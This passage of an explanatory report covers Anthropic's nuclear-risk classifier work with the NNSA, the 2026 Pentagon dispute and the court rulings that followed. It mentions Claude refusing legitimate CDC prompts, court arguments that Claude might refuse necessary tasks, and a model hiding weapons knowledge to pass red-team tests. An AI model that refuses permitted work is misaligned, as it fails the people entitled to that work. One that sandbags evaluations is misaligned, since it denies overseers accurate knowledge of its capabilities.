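Khlaaf's other concern was that AI companies could gain access to sensitive nuclear data through this kind of work. She developed the argument in *Fission for Algorithms*, a November 2025 AI Now Institute report that she co-wrote on the use of AI in nuclear regulation. Reactors and weapons draw on much of the same knowledge, and AI companies have little experience in handling nuclear secrets. A model trained on sensitive data may absorb some of it, and attackers may later find ways to extract it.

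The classifier project gave Anthropic little access of this kind because the NNSA shared so little. Khlaaf has more reason to worry about the wider trend. A presidential order of November 24, 2025 launched the Genesis Mission, a national program to speed up science with AI. The NNSA then asked AI developers and others for ideas on integrating AI into its critical operations. The subjects included building AI in classified settings and preparing data for AI training. One aim was to develop nuclear weapons faster.

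Khlaaf's two objections are in some tension. If AI companies do obtain nuclear secrets, their models might eventually contain dangerous information, and a tool that recognizes attempts to extract it would be more useful than she allows.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest in good relations with the nuclear agencies. On July 9, 2025, six weeks before it announced the classifier, it said Lawrence Livermore was making Claude available to about 10,000 scientists, researchers and staff. Livermore designs nuclear warheads, and Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise use* (2025) lists nuclear deterrence first among the research fields Claude would support. Anthropic didn't publish the price. It called this deal a "blueprint" too, this time for using AI in government research.

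The safety work and the sales helped each other. When Anthropic disclosed the testing in 2024, Axios wrote that putting Claude into a Top Secret environment paved the way for similar partnerships with other agencies. By August 2025, Axios was reporting that the big AI companies had started selling their models to the government at deep discounts, presumably because they expected to benefit from the relationships later. Khlaaf has since accused Anthropic of using a "veneer of safety" to market itself. She thinks the company has focused too much on possible catastrophes and too little on the harm chatbots already do, including through ordinary errors.

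Still, the timing doesn't suggest that Anthropic invented the safety work to win the Livermore deal. The NNSA began testing Claude more than a year earlier. The classifier monitors ordinary users and brings in no obvious revenue, and Anthropic volunteered that the classifier had wrongly flagged conversations about the news. A company can want both safer models and government customers, and its motives don't affect how well the classifier works.

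The commercial interest matters more for what the public hears. Anthropic chose which results to release, and the NNSA is the only outside body known to have checked them. The NNSA also oversees Livermore, and by the end of 2025 it was looking for AI developers to work with on its own weapons programs. DOE laboratories also helped build the classifier, but Anthropic hasn't said which ones, so Livermore may have been both a customer and a co-developer. If Anthropic's account of the classifier had been too favorable, the NNSA would have been best placed to correct it but would have had reasons not to do so.

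## The break with the US government and the fate of the work, 2026

In 2026 the NNSA halted work with Anthropic because of a dispute over a Pentagon contract. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law wasn't written with AI in mind.

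Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, cited a Washington Post account in which the standoff came to a head over a hypothetical nuclear attack. The two sides disagreed about whether the military could use Claude to shoot down a missile heading for the United States. That disagreement concerned missile defense, while the NNSA was working with Anthropic to keep people from building a nuclear bomb.

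On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. The company refused on February 26. On February 27, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies like the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

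### The NNSA's pause

Within days, in early March, the NNSA told its teams to "pause work" that used Anthropic's AI and NNSA funding, and it issued stop-work orders to Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's lawsuit in San Francisco, listed these steps in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

The agency's public statement was milder. A spokesperson told Salem that the DOE was reviewing all its contracts and uses of Anthropic technology, as the president had directed. Someone who read only that statement, in a March 6 article, could easily have assumed that the work continued during the review.

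A stop-work order in federal contracting normally suspends work for up to 90 days while the agency decides whether to resume or end it, so the NNSA hadn't necessarily canceled the work. The orders also suggest that the agency still had some active arrangement with Anthropic in early 2026, which hadn't been obvious because the Claude Opus 4.5 system card didn't list the NNSA as a pre-release tester.

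The scope of the arrangement is less clear. Taken literally, the instruction to pause included red teaming, since NNSA staff can't question Claude without using it. But the instruction could also have referred to more ordinary uses. On the day of the president's order, Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reported that Claude was available at two DOE laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Lawrence Berkeley. Livermore gets most of its money from the NNSA, so many of its researchers probably had to pause their use of Claude. Berkeley gets most of its money from the DOE's science office, so the NNSA's instruction would have mattered less there.

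On February 28 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian reactors and is independent of the DOE, also refused a request to authorize a Claude model and called its use "strictly prohibited".

In March, Fast Company reported fears that the break would set back research on nuclear risks from AI. The fears were reasonable, because Anthropic can't replace the NNSA with a contractor. During a pause, the company could train and release models that no government weapons specialist had tested.

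### The president's order in court

Anthropic sued on March 9. On March 26, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued the *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026). The injunction, which took effect a week later, temporarily barred the defendant agencies from enforcing the president's order or anything they had done in response to it. The NNSA would no longer be able to rely on the president's order to keep the pause and the stop-work orders in place. The DOE posted the injunction on its website, and Lin required the government to certify by April 6 that it was complying.

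So the NNSA probably had to lift the pause formally, but it didn't have to resume testing Claude. Lin wrote that agencies could still do anything that had been lawful before the president's order, and that the Pentagon, for example, could switch to another AI provider. The NNSA had joined the partnership voluntarily and could presumably leave it for ordinary reasons, such as a lack of staff or a preference for testing another company's model.

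Lin made her final ruling on August 27, six months after the president's post. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had acted without giving the company a fair chance to respond. She rejected a separate claim that the president's order violated the separation of powers. The ruling barred the administration from enforcing the rules that cut Anthropic off from the federal government, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*.

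Anthropic also won a claim against most of the agencies under a law that forbids them to impose sanctions without legal authority. It lost that claim against agencies that had taken no relevant action or only interim measures, which the Daily Journal's *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished Anthropic over AI safety refusals* described as tentative actions. The NNSA's pause looks more like an interim measure than a termination, so the DOE may have won on this point. Lin's finding that the president's order was unlawful retaliation would still stand.

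The government can try to overturn that finding. It appealed the March injunction on April 2 but didn't ask for an emergency stay, and both sides then had the appeal paused until the D.C. Circuit ruled in a related case. Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* that the government was expected to fight the August ruling. If a higher court sided with the government, the president's order could bind the NNSA again.

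By mid-April, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, were starting to use Mythos, Anthropic's new model, according to news reports that Lin cited. NASA had ended at least some of its access to Anthropic's models around the time of the president's order. The public record of the lawsuit establishes that the NNSA paused its work. The other agencies' use of Mythos makes a quiet restart at the NNSA plausible, but it isn't evidence of one, and the injunction alone doesn't show that the work resumed.

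On April 7, five days after the injunction took effect, Anthropic announced its plan to deploy Mythos for cybersecurity. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies on the model, but the NNSA would have had very little time for a nuclear evaluation between the end of the legal pause and the announcement. The agency could have run one during the pause only by making an exception to its own instructions.

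### The Pentagon's designation

Hegseth's supply-chain risk designation is separate from the president's order and doesn't directly cover the DOE. He relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge the designation in two different courts.

The first law, from 2010, lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive Pentagon computer systems if an adversary might use it to sabotage them. Lin found that Anthropic didn't meet this definition and noted that the law doesn't let the secretary keep a company from serving other agencies. In a four-page memo, the Pentagon had justified the designation by warning of possible "backdoors" into Claude. By the time Lin ruled, the government had largely abandoned that argument and relied instead on its distrust of the company.

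The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the Pentagon's use of it 2–1. The majority held that the Pentagon had enough reason to consider the use of Claude on its systems, by its staff or contractors, a security risk (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The Pentagon may therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defense work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

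On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, citing the conflict with Lin's ruling and arguing that the decision gave the defense secretary and others "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had apparently not answered by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full D.C. Circuit had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch.

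| Measure | Who it covers | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| President's order to stop using Anthropic's technology | All federal agencies, including the DOE | Unlawful, according to the California court |
| Hegseth's ban on business with Anthropic | All military contractors | Unlawful, according to the California court |
| Designation under the 2010 law | Sensitive Pentagon systems | Unlawful, according to the California court |
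| Exclusion under the 2018 law | Pentagon systems and defense work | Upheld by the D.C. Circuit, with a rehearing request apparently pending on November 20 |

Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic could have hurt the NNSA's testing more than the designation. Amazon, whose Top Secret cloud hosted the first tests, also sells cloud services to the Pentagon. If the ban had stood, Amazon would have had to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, and the NNSA might have lost the system it used for the tests even if it wanted to continue them. Lin ruled that Hegseth had no authority to impose the ban. The D.C. Circuit's decision doesn't restore it, because that decision concerned the narrower exclusion under the 2018 law.

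The decision could still affect the nuclear laboratories indirectly. They do some work for the Pentagon and may have to stop using Claude for that work. The 2018 law also gives similar powers to the heads of other agencies, so an energy secretary who distrusted Anthropic might try to use the law in the same way.

But the Pentagon's reason for distrust doesn't apply well to red teaming. The D.C. Circuit's majority accepted that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary, which would be dangerous in the middle of an operation. Nobody depends on Claude's help during red teaming, and the testers are looking for bad behavior. A dishonest developer could perhaps train a model to pass the test by hiding what it knows about weapons. That would be a reason for the NNSA to test more carefully, and stopping the tests would make the deception harder to discover.

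### Could the classifier continue alone?

The break threatened the testing more than the classifier. Anthropic already had the NNSA's list of nuclear risk indicators, and it runs the classifier on its own service. The president's order that agencies stop using Anthropic's products didn't prevent the company from monitoring its commercial users. The pause at the NNSA is therefore not evidence that Anthropic withdrew the classifier.

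A long break would probably make the classifier less useful, though. Without the agency, Anthropic could still respond to new ways of disguising a question, but no one with access to the secrets would be there to confirm that it was separating dangerous questions from harmless ones correctly. The indicators also came out of tests on models from 2024 and early 2025. A more capable model might give real help with topics that the NNSA considered harmless when it wrote the list.

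The lawsuit also revealed some details of how Anthropic monitors government users. According to the district court, Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, scores prompts for risk but can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. The nuclear conversations Anthropic can investigate must therefore come mainly from commercial users, and the break with the government didn't affect them.

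The commercial version of Claude can refuse government specialists who work on dangerous subjects. In 2025 it refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Government lawyers repeatedly cited the incident in the case against Anthropic, although Lin found no evidence that the CDC thought the refusals were malicious or was unhappy with the fix. Nuclear safeguards could easily block staff at a weapons laboratory in the same way, since their work involves asking about warheads. A company that wants to sell to the nuclear agencies has to refuse such questions from the public while answering them for approved customers.

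### Nuclear risk in Anthropic's 2026 policies and hiring

While the NNSA's role was in doubt, nuclear weapons became less prominent in Anthropic's published safety documents. Its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy had set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. The weapons thresholds in the system cards for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, covered only chemical and biological weapons.

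The break may explain why the April card treated nuclear weapons separately, since the card came out less than six weeks after the NNSA's pause. But Anthropic also had older reasons to do so. It couldn't check a nuclear threshold itself and depended on an agency that could stop testing at any time. Anthropic may also have decided, like many of the nuclear security experts who met with the industry in 2025, that a lack of nuclear material holds back would-be bomb builders more than a lack of information does. These explanations are compatible, and the dates alone don't show which of them mattered.

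Nuclear risk remained in Anthropic's compliance framework for California's SB 53. The law counts expert-level help with a nuclear or radiological weapon as a catastrophic risk, so a large developer could hardly leave the subject out, and its inclusion is limited evidence of the company's own priorities. Still, the framework is a public commitment on nuclear risk that doesn't depend on Anthropic's relations with the federal government.

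Anthropic's hiring is better evidence of what it wanted to do, since no law required the hiring. In July 2026, four months after the NNSA's pause, the company was advertising for an enforcement analyst for radiological and nuclear harms. Such an analyst presumably decides what to do about users whose conversations look dangerous, and would have little to do if Anthropic had stopped looking for those conversations. This is modest evidence that some nuclear monitoring continued, with the 2025 classifier or a successor. Anthropic's undated advertisement for a researcher familiar with the NNSA's programs suggests that the company expected to keep dealing with the agency, but it may predate the break.

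The narrower thresholds make it harder for outsiders to hold Anthropic to account. Under the earlier policy, outsiders couldn't see the NNSA's results, but they knew that a bad enough result would require the ASL-3 safeguards. The thresholds in the 2026 cards include no comparable trigger for nuclear weapons. If the NNSA resumed testing and found that a new model gave dangerous help, the public couldn't tell from those thresholds what Anthropic would have to do.
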